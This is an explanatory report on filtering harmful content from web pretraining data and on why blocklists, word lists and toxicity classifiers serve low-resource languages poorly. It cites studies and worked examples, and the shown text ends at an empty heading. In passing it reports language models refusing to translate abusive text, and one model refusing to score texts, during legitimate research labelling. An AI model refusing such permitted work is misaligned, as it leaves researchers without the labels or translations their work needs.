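# Missing harmful-content filtering in low-resource pretraining data

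## How web text is filtered before a model learns from it

A large language model acquires most of its knowledge during pretraining, when it learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text. This pretraining data comes largely from the public web, which contains pornography, hate speech, private addresses and phone numbers, and occasionally instructions for causing serious harm. Nobody can read billions of pages, so the people who assemble pretraining data (corpus builders) rely on automatic filters. Researchers developed most of these filters for English and a few other widely written languages. Text in most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages passes through weaker versions of them or none.

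Most open corpora start from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has archived web pages since 2008 and makes the archive available for free. In *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, a study for the Mozilla Foundation, Baack (2024) reviewed 47 text-generating models published between 2019 and October 2023 and found that at least 30 had used a filtered version of Common Crawl. More than 80% of the training text for GPT-3, the model behind the first ChatGPT, came from the archive. The archive is still growing, and Common Crawl reports that the October 2026 crawl alone holds 2.16 billion pages.

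### One page through the pipeline

Imagine a thread on a Swahili discussion forum. Two users trade insults, and a third posts somebody's full name, email address and phone number.

Whether the thread enters the archive depends on links. Common Crawl scores each web domain by how easily one can reach it from other domains, and takes more pages from domains with higher scores. Baack points out that this works against communities whose sites attract few links. The crawler also runs from the United States, so a site that offers several languages may serve it the English version. Vaughan (2025), an engineer at Common Crawl, describes an attempt to correct the imbalance, in which 67 volunteers contributed over 4,700 addresses in other languages. The thread's insults don't keep it out, because Common Crawl's staff deliberately keep hate speech in the archive for people who study it and leave whoever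 uses the data to sort the content.

The next steps vary from corpus to corpus. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) documents a typical English pipeline in unusual detail, and *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to more than a thousand other languages. The pipeline starts with a blocklist of web addresses, whose pages the software drops without analyzing their content. A page's language affects this step only indirectly, because somebody had to know about a site to put it on the list. FineWeb's blocklist targets adult sites, so the forum passes. A text extractor then removes code, menus and other page elements and keeps the running text. Language hardly matters at this step.

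Nearly every step after language identification depends on its result. A small statistical model predicts a page's language from short runs of characters and attaches a confidence score. FineWeb kept pages that scored at least 0.65 for English, about 40% of the total. For the remaining 60%, FineWeb2 set a separate cut-off for each language, because confidence scores differ between languages. Its test models did best with cut-offs above 0.8 for Arabic and Russian, but around 0.3 for Swahili, and even that discarded almost 65% of the pages labelled as Swahili.

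If a language identifier has no label for a page's language, the page is either dropped or labelled as another language. Widely used tools cover between 107 and 1,880 languages, but they don't necessarily identify all of them accurately. *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) tested eight popular identifiers on five older test sets and on web text in 109 languages, labelled by volunteers who spoke them, mostly language-technology researchers. No tool did well on every kind of text, and the older tests had overstated accuracy on web pages for many languages. Part of the problem is that the only training text available for most small languages is religious, and a forum quarrel full of slang looks nothing like a Bible translation. Presumably this step accidentally removes some abusive text in small languages, while some is kept under the wrong label and then checked by filters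 meant for a different language.

Quality rules come next. They mostly measure countable features of the text, such as average word length, the number of repeated lines, the share of lines that end in punctuation (FineWeb drops a page if the share is 0.12 or less), and how many of the language's most common words appear (FineWeb2 requires two). These rules are meant to catch gibberish and boilerplate, so a fluent, well-punctuated hate tract passes all of them. They also need adjusting for every language, since Chinese words tend to be short and German ones long. Thai script leaves no spaces between words, so software has to find the word boundaries before it can count words. Where a language had no word splitter, Penedo and colleagues used the one for its closest relative.

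Deduplication, the removal of near-copies, also depends on word boundaries. The usual method, MinHash, cuts each page into overlapping runs of five words and computes 112 numerical fingerprints from them, in 14 groups of eight. If two pages match on all eight fingerprints in any group, the software treats them as copies and keeps only one. FineWeb's builders chose these settings to catch pages at least 75% alike. Deduplication is somewhat relevant to harm, because a model is more likely to memorise text that is repeated many times in its training data. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) cites experiments in which deduplication made attacks that extract private text from a model considerably less successful. The survey gives the usual order as quality filtering, deduplication, then toxicity filtering, although FineWeb2's builders deduplicated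 first.

Apart from the blocklist, no step so far has checked the thread for harm. The toxicity filter does this, using either a word list or a classifier. A word list drops or labels any page that contains certain offensive or sexual terms. A toxicity classifier scores a text for abuse, hate or sexual content after training on examples that people have labelled. The language of the page matters most at this step. An English word list won't match a Swahili insult, and a classifier needs either labelled Swahili examples or training in languages similar enough for what it learned to carry over (cross-lingual transfer). *Apertus* (2025), for example, describes an open multilingual model whose training data was filtered for toxicity in nine languages, eight of them European. Swahili was not one of them, so that filter would have let the thread's insults through.

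Masking personal data is usually the last step. Software searches the page for strings with a fixed form and replaces them with a placeholder, keeping the rest of the page. FineWeb's builders masked email addresses and public IP addresses, the numbers that identify machines on the internet. Apertus's developers also masked international bank account numbers. An email address has the same form in a Swahili sentence as in an English one, so both recipes remove the one in the thread, but they leave the name and the phone number.

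### Different harms, different detectors

"Harmful content" here covers at least four things: sexual material, abuse and hate, exposed personal data, and hazardous knowledge, which is technical information that could help someone cause mass harm, such as with a biological weapon. These kinds of text have little in common. Pornography clusters on certain sites and has a recognisable vocabulary, so blocklists and word lists catch some of it. Hateful text may contain no listed word. A leaked address may appear in a polite sentence, and a dangerous laboratory protocol reads like any other protocol, so a classifier trained on insults is unlikely to flag either.

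Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, measured how poorly a detector built for one kind of harm finds others. They divided harmful English web pages into five groups (hate and violence, ideological harm such as health disinformation, sexual content, illegal activities, and self-harm) and ran HateBERT, a model built to detect hate speech, on all five. It found 29% of the harmful pages, and 78% after retraining on examples from every group. GPT-4 Omni labeled the test pages by following a detailed prompt, so these percentages measure agreement with another model, but the gap is too wide for that to explain. The best detector the researchers trained themselves caught 88% of the harmful sexual pages but only 44% of the hateful or violent ones.

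Filtering is difficult largely because harmful text is hard to distinguish from text that discusses harm. A news report on a riot may quote slurs, and a suicide-prevention page may mention methods. Mendu and colleagues label such pages "topical", separate them from "toxic" ones, and argue that a corpus should retain them. Their detector made the most errors on reports of hateful statements. The distinction is hard to make even in English, with a quarter of a million training examples, and it will not be easier in Hausa or Quechua.

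The choice of filter determines which harms a corpus builder removes. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, reviewed 55 technical reports on English language models, sorted the filtering methods into eight types, and ran seven filters over the same samples of Common Crawl. The filters removed quite different material. One popular word list cut mentions of Western women by 4.2% and of Western men by 2.3%, while Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier, cut both by roughly 0.1%. Readers therefore learn very little from a report that a corpus "has been filtered" unless it also names the filter and the languages it was applied to.

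### What makes a language low-resource

In this report, a low-resource language is one with little digital text or few labelled datasets and tools, however many people speak it. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) examines 150 papers that use the term and finds limited consensus on what qualifies, with several kinds of scarcity mixed together. *Endangered Languages are not Low-Resourced!* (2021), a polemic, criticizes researchers for applying the label to Bengali, which has 228 million speakers, and even to Japanese and Chinese. *A Survey on Recent Approaches for Natural Language Processing in Low-Resource Scenarios* (2020) describes a spectrum that shifts with the task. One project on tagging parts of speech used one or two thousand labelled words, while 350,000 labelled examples counted as low-resource in another on text generation.

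Harm filters depend more on labelled data than on the quantity of text. A language can have millions of web pages but no dataset of abusive comments, or have a decent hate-speech dataset but none for hazardous chemistry.

### Prevalence, precision and recall

Prevalence is the share of texts in a corpus that are harmful. A filter's precision is the share of the texts it flags that are harmful, and its recall is the share of harmful texts that it flags.

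Suppose a corpus holds 100,000 pages in some language and 4,000 of them are harmful. Prevalence is 4%, close to the 4.1% that Mendu and colleagues estimate for Common Crawl in their English-only study. A filter flags 5,000 pages, of which 3,200 are harmful. Its precision is 3,200 out of 5,000, or 64%, and its recall is 3,200 out of 4,000, or 80%. If the builders delete everything flagged, 800 harmful pages remain for the model to learn from. With a recall of 30%, 2,800 would remain. Deleting the 5,000 flagged pages also removes 1,800 harmless ones, a loss that is acceptable in English but may not be in a language with little text.

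A filter's precision can collapse on a corpus with a smaller share of harmful pages, even if its recall and false-alarm rate stay the same. On 100,000 pages of which only 400 are harmful, the same filter still catches 80% of the harmful pages, or 320, but it also flags nearly 1,900 harmless ones, so its precision falls to about 15%. Published precision figures tend to be too high for this reason. Mendu and colleagues, for example, reduced the share of harmless pages in their data, so their detectors would have lower precision on the raw web.

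Language identification has the same problem. When a language is rare on the web and related to a common one, even a small error rate on the common language's pages produces more mislabeled pages than there are genuine ones. Penedo and colleagues note that mislabeled pages sometimes make up more than 90% of what a pipeline has collected for a small language. Any estimate of harmful text in that language would then be based mostly on text in a different language.

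### Three ways a filter can be missing

The necessary tools do not exist for every language. *Mangosteen* (2025), which describes a Thai corpus, observes that some languages need their own word splitter, or a newly trained model to remove pornography and gambling pages, before filtering can work. Training such a model requires finding speakers of the language to label examples.

A tool may also exist but work poorly. Language identifiers are the best-documented example, since many have a label for a language but still misclassify its web pages. Tools probably also work less well on dialects, even those of large languages. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), on a corpus of European Portuguese, notes that multilingual datasets often blur regional variants. A classifier trained to detect insults in Brazilian text could well miss some that are used in Portugal. Such gaps are easy to overlook because the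 corpus documentation will correctly list the language as covered.

In other cases, a usable tool exists but the corpus builders did not apply it. Fixing this requires a decision to filter and some computing time, but no new research. It can be hard to tell this case from the first. For a language outside Apertus's nine, the answer depends on whether anyone had already published a classifier or the labelled data to train one. For many commercial models, outsiders cannot tell at all. Stranisci and Hardmeier list ten, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, whose reports mention no filtering of harmful pretraining text.

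None of this shows that missing filters do damage. That depends first on how much harmful text gets through, and the amount could be small. FineWeb2 covers 1,868 combinations of language and script, and in 70% of them more than half the documents come from Bible- or Wikipedia-related sites, which are likely to contain little pornography or abuse. The amount is also hard to measure, because counting harmful pages requires either a working detector, which these languages lack, or speakers willing to read many unpleasant pages.

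Harmful text that gets through the filters may have little effect on how a model behaves, because small languages make up a small share of most pretraining data, the model can learn the same insults and dangerous instructions from English, and later safety training teaches it to decline harmful requests. Filtering also has a drawback. Wang and colleagues report evidence that removing toxic text makes a model less likely to produce toxicity but also worse at recognising it. If a model refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it in Swahili, unfiltered Swahili text is one possible cause. Others include a shortage of Swahili examples in the safety training.

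## Lists of banned sites and banned words

Site blocklists and word lists are the oldest harm filters. Checking a page against a list takes little computing time and requires no labelled examples. But people have to write the entries, and those people mostly know high-resource languages.

### Site blocklists

Several open corpora rely on UT1, a free collection of blocklists from a university in Toulouse, France. Abadji, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues applied it to OSCAR, a multilingual corpus drawn from Common Crawl, in *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022). They describe UT1 as a set of folders, one per theme (adult sites, gambling, blogs and so on), that schools normally use to control what pupils can open. People contribute addresses by hand, and programs find more through indexes, search engines and addresses already on file. Fabrice Prigent maintains the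 collection and updates it two or three times a week. Its adult folder held about 3.7 million records in 2022.

The software matches pages by their addresses alone. Each folder contains a list of domains and a list of longer addresses. For a page at example.com/forum/thread-12, the software checks both lists. If example.com is on the first, every page on the site matches. The second lets the maintainer ban one part of a site that also carries plenty of ordinary material, such as a social network.

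If a large pornography site has Swahili pages, its entry therefore covers them along with the English ones.

People who use these lists complain about false alarms. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a similar list, originally meant for universities, of about 4.6 million addresses, about 98% of them adult sites. The corpus builders ran it over 832 million pages, and 6.04 million (0.73%) matched. They inspected every address that had matched more than 4,000 times and found pop-culture news sites and blogging platforms among them. Fewer than 100 domains were wrongly listed, but they were large enough to account for a significant portion of what the list removed.

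Abadji and colleagues checked the first 100 French pages that UT1 marked as adult and found that 77 were pornographic or sexually explicit. Most of the others came from sites that should not have been on the list, perhaps because an address that once hosted pornography had changed owners. Two came from LGBTQI+ sites, and in the whole French sample one gay magazine, *Têtu*, accounted for 3.2% of the pages marked as adult. Partly because of such errors, OSCAR and *GlotCC* (2024), a corpus for minority languages, label pages from listed sites and let users decide whether to delete them.

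It is harder to establish how much the list misses. UT1 matched only 32,870 of about 52 million French pages, or 0.06%. Abadji and colleagues suspect that the true share is much higher, because *Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021) found pornography in about 1.6% of sentences from an earlier OSCAR release, with languages weighted by size.

The results in *Perplexed by Quality* (Jansen, Tong and colleagues, 2022) also suggest that the blocklist misses harmful text. In one gigabyte of OSCAR text, the blocklist had labelled only 23 documents harmful. The researchers trained a small language model only on adult text and measured each document's perplexity, which is low when a text resembles the model's training data. Depending on the cut-off, this method flagged between 0.49% and 1.01% of a gigabyte. If the documents were about as long as those in Abadji and colleagues'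 English sample, that is roughly 700 to 1,400 documents, at least 30 times as many as the blocklist found. This estimate deserves some caution, because other classifiers in the study labelled between 65% and 79% of the text harmful, a result the researchers considered absurd.

There appears to be no published count of UT1's entries by language. The closest substitute is a remark in *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) that UT1 includes "some Japanese websites". These were too few for the corpus builders, so they also blocked any site where more than a certain share of pages contained a banned expression or the name of a dating site. They set the thresholds by hand and knowingly blocked many harmless sites to catch more harmful ones. If UT1 has gaps in Japanese, which has an enormous web, it very likely has larger ones in Lao or Hausa.

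Ad blockers also depend on hand-kept lists, and *Filter List Generation for Underserved Regions* (2019) reports that the main ones target English sites, plus anything popular enough to appear on them too. People who browse in languages with fewer or poorer speakers get worse blocking. UT1 probably has a similar bias, since a program that follows links from known addresses tends to stay among sites closely linked to them. A pornography site in a small language, with few links from abroad, could go unlisted for years.

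Even a complete blocklist would remove little abusive text. Insults appear on forums and under news articles, and banning those domains outright would discard too much usable text to be justified.

### The C4 and mC4 word lists

Filters use a word list to check the page itself. The most influential list comes from Shutterstock, a stock-photo company that wanted to keep rude words out of its search suggestions. Shutterstock's *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* (2012) says that the selection is subjective and was guided by the question "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" The English list has more than 400 entries, according to Knowing Machines' *9 Ways To See A Dataset*.

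Researchers at Google then used the list for a purpose its makers hadn't planned, to filter C4, a corpus of English pages from Common Crawl's April 2019 archive. They deleted every page that contained even one entry, regardless of the page's length or subject.

Xue, Constant and colleagues (2020), in *mT5*, applied the same rule to mC4, which covers 101 languages. They replaced another of C4's filters because it relied on English punctuation. On offensive text, they say only that they removed pages containing bad words, and they cite Shutterstock's lists. Of the 28 lists, two are for French, one of them Canadian, and one is for Klingon, a language invented for *Star Trek*. The lists therefore cover at most 26 of mC4's languages and leave at least 75 without one. Shutterstock has no list for Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba or Amharic, or for Bengali, Indonesian, Urdu or Vietnamese, which have huge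 numbers of speakers.

Xue and colleagues don't explain what happened to pages in those languages. Presumably the software had no entries to compare them with and let them through. It could instead have used the English list, but that would have caught very little besides English loanwords.

Nobody maintains Shutterstock's lists any more, according to *LDNOOBW V2*, an unofficial successor that merges profanity lists from around the web. It contains more than 50,000 words in 75 languages, which its makers say still need review by native speakers. *GlotCC* also used a list of pornographic keywords, but most of the entries are Chinese, so the list can't do much for the minority languages the corpus is meant to serve.

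### Toxicity-200

Meta made a much more systematic attempt. *No Language Left Behind* (Costa-jussà, Cross and colleagues, 2022) describes a translation system for some 200 languages and Toxicity-200, a set of word lists with one for each language. The researchers wanted to detect translations that add an insult or obscenity, and they warn against assuming that the lists are suitable for moderating content. Still, Toxicity-200 covers far more languages than the other lists discussed here, and the researchers published detection scores.

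The lists began as a single list in English, mostly American English, which was sent to professional translators in a template. For each entry, the template gave the part of speech, the register (slang, vulgar, formal), the category (slurs, sex-related terms and so on) and a pointer to a dictionary definition of the offensive sense, with space for inflected forms. Translators could replace a word that was offensive only in some contexts with a less ambiguous phrase of up to three words. They could also add around forty local terms with no direct English equivalent, and a second translator could review the result. The finished lists range from 36 to 6,078 entries, with a median of 143.

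The software converts each line of text to lower case and searches it for the entries on a list. An entry matches only if it has a space, or the start or end of the line, on each side. The software flags the line if it finds at least one entry or, in a stricter version, at least two different entries. Spaces don't separate words well enough for this in Burmese, Chinese, Korean, Assamese and Oriya, so for these languages it first splits both the text and the list into fragments with a tool called SentencePiece.

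Costa-jussà and colleagues ran a test with English comments that people had labelled, 13.8% of them as toxic. Because no such labels existed for all 200 languages, they translated the comments with their own system. The table gives the results, with a coin flip for comparison. F1 combines precision and recall into one number and is low if either is low. The average covers only languages that the system translated reasonably well.

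| Comments | Entries needed to flag | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English (original) | 1 | 62.8% | 71.4% | 66.8 |
| English (original) | 2 | 88.1% | 19.7% | 32.3 |
| French (translated) | 1 | 59.6% | 63.6% | 61.6 |
| French (translated) | 2 | 79.2% | 14.2% | 24.1 |
| Average over languages | 1 | 56.0% | 22.8% | 29.0 |
| Average over languages | 2 | 76.0% | 3.2% | 5.8 |
| Coin flip | – | 14.1% | 51.4% | 22.2 |

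Outside English, the word lists keep fairly high precision but lose most of their recall. Out of 1,000 toxic comments, the English list catches 714 and the average list catches 228. The average F1 is only seven points above that of a coin flip, though this comparison somewhat understates the lists' usefulness, since a coin flip also flags half of all harmless comments and the average list flags 2.6%. Among the languages plotted, Hindi, Kannada, Maithili, Telugu and Magahi scored lowest. Hindi has hundreds of millions of speakers, so even a widely spoken language can score poorly. Costa-jussà and colleagues think these scores are low partly because their software splits the scripts of these languages badly.

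The test method distorts these scores in both directions. Translation software sometimes softens or drops an insult, and the list is then marked down for missing a word that isn't there, which makes recall look worse than it is. But the average leaves out the languages with the poorest translations, which are probably among the smallest. Both the lists and the comments were also originally in English, so the test contains few of the insults that people come up with in Maithili or Wolof. Recall on abuse that speakers actually write could well be lower than 22.8%.

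### How word lists fail

Lists miss some words only because they don't include every form. Swahili marks the plural at the front of a noun, so *mjinga* ("fool") becomes *wajinga* ("fools"), and a list that contains only the singular won't match the plural. Translators can write out each form, which is why the Czech and Polish versions of Toxicity-200 have 2,534 and 2,004 entries, many times the median. In Turkish or Quechua, where speakers stack several suffixes on one word, there are too many forms to write out. The software could instead search for entries inside longer words, but then it would find "ass" in "bass", an example from Costa-jussà and colleagues.

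The same choice arises in languages written without spaces between words. A rule that requires a space on each side of an entry will almost never find a match in Thai or Burmese. If the software ignores word boundaries, a Chinese list containing 性 ("sex") will match 可能性, the ordinary word for "possibility". Splitting the text into fragments first is a compromise, but it fails whenever the tool splits an insult differently in a sentence than in the list.

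Word lists can also miss words because of how they are spelled. Meta didn't ask its translators for nonstandard spellings or for digits in place of letters, although it didn't discourage them. People use both to get past moderators. Many others write in nonstandard ways without trying to evade moderation. Yoruba speakers often leave out tone marks online, and people type Russian in Latin letters, which a Cyrillic list can't match. Xue and colleagues' language identifier recognised six such romanised variants in mC4.

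Lists can also flag harmless words that look like obscene ones. In Swedish, *slut* means "end" and *fart* means "speed". These words cause no trouble if each list is applied only to its own language, but software that mistakes a Swedish page for English will apply the English list to it, and such mistakes are much more common in small languages. A word's meaning can also vary between countries that share a language. *Coger* is an everyday verb for "take" in Spain and a vulgar word for sex in Mexico and Argentina, but Shutterstock has a single Spanish list. When Costa-jussà and colleagues compared languages, they corrected for uneven false alarms by subtracting each list's rate of matches in the Bible, because the Bible's content should be about equally toxic in every language.

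Much abuse uses no listed word, and better lists would not fix this, because people insult each other with metaphors, innuendo and the names of animals. Before and during the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, radio broadcasters called Tutsi people *inyenzi*, which is Kinyarwanda for "cockroaches". Adding the word to a list would remove transcripts of the broadcasts, but also pages about pest control and histories of the genocide.

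### What the English list removed

Researchers have studied the English list most closely. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt C4 with and without the word rule. The rule cut the corpus from 395 million pages to 365 million (about 8%) and from 198 billion words and punctuation marks to 156 billion (21%). The average deleted page was more than three times as long as the average surviving one, as one would expect when a single match is enough to remove a page, because a long page has more chances to contain one.

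Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 of the deleted pages by vocabulary into 50 clusters to find out what the pages were about. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Other clusters dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. Some of those pages may have been hateful, which grouping by topic wouldn't show, but it's hard to believe that most were.

The researchers also searched for 22 kinds of identity terms and found that mentions of sexual orientation were more strongly associated with deletion than mentions of race or ethnicity. They read a random sample of 50 deleted pages and found that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were inoffensive or non-sexual. The list therefore correctly removed most of these pages, but it also removed discussions of same-sex marriage.

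Their best-known result is that the word rule deleted 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. A statistical model trained on 60 million tweets and US census data assigned each page to the variety of English it most resembled. Part of the gap may come from the model. If it learned from Twitter to associate swearing with African American English, it would put pages containing swearing into that category whoever wrote them. But this error would have to be very large to explain a sevenfold difference, and the list contains reclaimed slurs that Black speakers use among themselves without offence.

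Dodge and colleagues recommend against filtering web corpora with blocklists of words, and they published a version of C4 without the word rule so that others could choose whether to apply it. Several later pipelines avoid the rule, though not necessarily because of this study. FineWeb's builders screened for adult material by site, and Apertus's developers used toxicity classifiers. The builders of the Japanese corpus kept a word list but applied it to whole sites, so a single listed word on one page does not get a large site removed. None of these choices removes the bias entirely. UT1, for example, lists some LGBTQI+ sites.

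For small languages, the evidence is against simply writing more lists and deleting whatever they match. Suppose a list performed on the previous section's corpus, where 4,000 of the 100,000 pages are harmful, as the average Toxicity-200 list did on comments. It would remove about 900 harmful pages and 2,500 harmless ones. It would probably remove more harmless pages if the pages were long, because long pages offer more chances for a stray match. Requiring a page to match two entries would spare nearly all the harmless pages but catch only about 130 of the 4,000 harmful ones.

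## Toxicity classifiers and how well they carry over to other languages

A toxicity classifier learns from whole labelled texts, so it can catch insults that are missing from word lists. But most of the labelled texts are in English and a few other large languages. For other languages, corpus builders can apply an existing classifier through a shared multilingual representation, translate the text into English, use a large language model to classify it, or pay speakers to label examples.

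### How a classifier learns

*Data, Data Everywhere* (2024), a guide to building pretraining datasets, describes a typical English toxicity classifier. Its developers started from DeBERTa, a small language model that had already learned general English, and trained it for one pass over 320,000 comments labelled as toxic or harmless. The resulting classifier gives any English text a score from 0 (harmless) to 1 (toxic). On 50,000 web documents, its scores had a correlation of 0.8 with those of Perspective API, so the two tools mostly agree, though they could both be wrong about the same pages.

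Anyone filtering with such a classifier has to choose a cut-off, as Apertus's developers did, and drop the pages that score above it. A lower cut-off removes more toxic pages but also more harmless ones. To compare classifiers without choosing a cut-off, researchers plot recall against the share of harmless texts wrongly flagged at every possible cut-off and measure the area under the curve. This area, the ROC AUC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

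Mendu and colleagues' detector, HarmFormer, gives some idea of how well a classifier can work in English. Trained on 253,000 web pages, it takes up to 1,024 tokens of a page and labels it safe, topical or toxic for each of their five kinds of harm. Its F1 was 0.85 for toxic pages overall and 0.91 for sexual ones, but only 0.51 for hate and violence. These figures are probably a little high, because they measure agreement with GPT-4 Omni, which itself scored an F1 of 0.83 on pages that two experts had labelled by hand.

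### Shared sentence embeddings

Cross-lingual transfer usually relies on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Meta's SONAR encoder, for example, turns a sentence in any of 200 written languages into 1,024 numbers, and a sentence and its translation should get similar numbers. A small classifier can learn from English examples which embeddings indicate insults. It can then score a Swahili sentence without having trained on any Swahili examples.

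*MuTox* (Costa-jussà, Coria Meglioli and colleagues, 2024) presents a classifier of this kind, trained and tested on labelled speech collected for the purpose in 30 languages. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) describes its successor, OmniTOX, which uses a newer encoder that covers more than 1,600 languages. The classifier itself is very small, reducing the encoder's 1,024 numbers to 512, then 128, then a single score. The encoder stays fixed during training, which takes about five minutes on one graphics card.

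OmniTOX was trained on about 60,000 of the MuTox examples. Roughly 40% of these were in English or Spanish, and each of the other 28 languages had between 887 and 1,476. Its AUC averaged 0.860 over the 30 languages, compared with 0.798 for the MuTox classifier, and OmniTOX scored higher in 28 of them. Its AUC in individual languages ranged from 0.664 to 0.972. At 0.664, the classifier rates a harmless sentence as more toxic than a toxic one about a third of the time.

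Alastruey and colleagues also tested how much labels in each language matter. A classifier trained only on English and Spanish had an average AUC of 0.821, and one trained on all 30 languages with otherwise identical settings had 0.854. The better encoder accounted for 90% of OmniTOX's overall gain on MuTox.

This is encouraging for languages without labels, but 0.82 is not a reliable estimate for all of them. The test languages include Swahili, Bengali and Urdu, but most are national languages with plenty of text on the web. Alastruey and colleagues had no labelled data to validate the classifier on the other 1,570 or so languages. They warn that the encoder may represent languages with little training text less well. The encoder was also not trained to preserve the difference between a rude sentence and a polite one with the same meaning, and that difference could easily get lost in these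 languages.

A classifier with an AUC around 0.8 can also miss many toxic texts and flag many harmless ones. When Costa-jussà and colleagues set MuTox's cut-off so that about 30% of the utterances it flagged were toxic, it caught 58% of the toxic ones on average. Roughly 10% of the utterances in most of their test sets were toxic. In a corpus where only 4% of the texts are harmful, the same classifier with the same cut-off would flag about six harmless texts for every harmful one it flagged.

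OmniTOX scores single sentences, so using it to filter web pages also requires a rule for combining the scores across a page. If one flagged sentence is enough to drop a page, a classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless sentences would wrongly drop about 40% of harmless pages with 50 sentences each, assuming that the errors are independent. Averaging the scores avoids this but can hide a single vicious sentence in a long page.

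### Translating into English first

Corpus builders could instead translate each text into English and run an English classifier on the result. *Translate, then Detect* (Bell, Sánchez and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 17 languages, comparing 27 combinations of translation systems and classifiers on ten human-labelled datasets of real posts and comments.

For most languages, the alternative to translation is an existing classifier trained on a different kind of text or mainly on other languages. Translation beat the best of these in 13 of the 16 languages where the researchers could compare them. In seven languages, they also had a classifier trained on data from the same source as the test, which is ideal but rare, and translation still beat it in three. The table shows the AUC for nine of the languages, ordered by number of documents in FineWeb2, which Bell and colleagues use as a rough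 measure of a language's resources.

| Language | Documents in FineWeb2 (millions) | Classifier trained on matching data | Best other classifier | Translation, then English classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 0.3 | 0.88 | – | 0.99 |
| Telugu | 2.8 | – | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Tamil | 5.5 | – | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Hindi | 20.6 | – | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Thai | 35.9 | – | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Ukrainian | 47.6 | – | 0.64 | 0.85 |
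| Arabic | 57.8 | – | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Turkish | 88.8 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| Russian | 605.5 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.90 |

Each figure is the best of several combinations, which favours translation because it offers more combinations to choose from. This advantage doesn't seem to matter much, since translation still did better in 12 of the 16 languages when both methods used the same multilingual classifier.

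The scores below 0.5 are a bigger concern. In Hebrew, Hindi, Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu, every method did worse than chance. Translation scored higher in four of these languages, but neither method was useful there, so nine wins is a fairer count than 13. A classifier that can't process Tamil at all should still score about 0.5, so it's odd that so many scored consistently lower. Five of the six languages come from a single dataset of abusive comments in Indian languages, so reversed labels or some other problem with that dataset may be the cause.

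Bell and colleagues also found that translation helps more in languages with more resources and better translation systems. This is plausible, since a bad translation of a sentence will also distort any insult in it. But most of the languages at the low end of their comparison are the ones with the strange scores, so the trend is less certain than it looks. Amharic, which has by far the least text of the 17, had the highest score, 0.99, with translations from a small general-purpose model, and this result is hard to interpret.

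Translation can fail on toxic text in particular. Some slurs have no English equivalent, and large language models sometimes refuse to translate abuse. Bell and colleagues found that Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B model refused in several languages, most often in Thai. An English refusal contains no insults, so the classifier would presumably score it as harmless and let the original text through. After extra training on translation examples, the model refused less often in every language, and annotators found that it now translated every text in a sample of those it had earlier refused. The extra training improved toxicity detection in 11 of the 17 languages, mostly those with a lot of text, but sometimes made it worse in languages with less text.

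### Asking a large model to judge

A large language model can also act as the classifier. It receives the text and instructions and returns a label or score. This method requires no labelled training examples and lets the corpus builder describe in plain words what counts as harmful.

Bell and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to label text "toxic" or "not toxic". Translating the text into English and running an ordinary English classifier was more accurate than Llama in six of the seven languages they treated as low-resource. Llama also did better in six of the seven when it read an English translation instead of the original. Llama 3.1 8B was a small model even when Meta released it in 2024, so these results are weak evidence of how well today's best models would judge Tamil or Amharic. Those models would cost far more to run on billions of pages, though.

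Results also depend heavily on the combination of model and instructions. Mendu and colleagues refined their instructions on GPT-4 Omni, which found 79% of the toxic pages in their hand-labelled English test set. With the same instructions, Gemini 2 Flash found 55% and Gemma 2 27B found 23%. A corpus builder who switches to a cheaper model has to test the new model, which requires labelled pages in the target language.

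To keep costs down, corpus builders tend to have a large model label a sample of the texts, then train a small, fast classifier to reproduce its labels. HarmFormer and Celadon were both made this way. In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) built Celadon for old books and newspapers after finding that an existing classifier, trained on modern web text, handled historical documents badly. The existing classifier gave higher toxicity scores to passages with many capital letters and to ordinary words such as "fear" and "army". Errors from the scanning software probably made the problem worse.

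Arnett and colleagues had Llama 3.1 score two million texts from 0 to 3 on five scales: racial, gender-based, religious and disability-based bias, and violence. They had first compared it with Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. Claude 3 Haiku refused to score texts more often than the other two and tended to give the top score when the human annotators had not, while GPT-3.5 tended to score too low. Llama 3.1 agreed well with the annotators, but they had labelled only 15 passages. Celadon learned to rate toxicity entirely from Llama 3.1's scores, so it depends on instructions that its developers checked against only those passages. Llama 3.1 was also oversensitive to any description of violence, and Celadon may well be too.

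Celadon was trained on about 640,000 of the labelled texts, in English, French, German, Italian, Spanish, Polish, Portuguese, Dutch and Latin. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) reports using it to filter the historical part of a two-trillion-token collection of openly licensed text. The same method would work for a low-resource language only if the large model could label text in that language accurately enough to train a classifier, and someone who speaks the language would have to check this.

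### Labels from speakers

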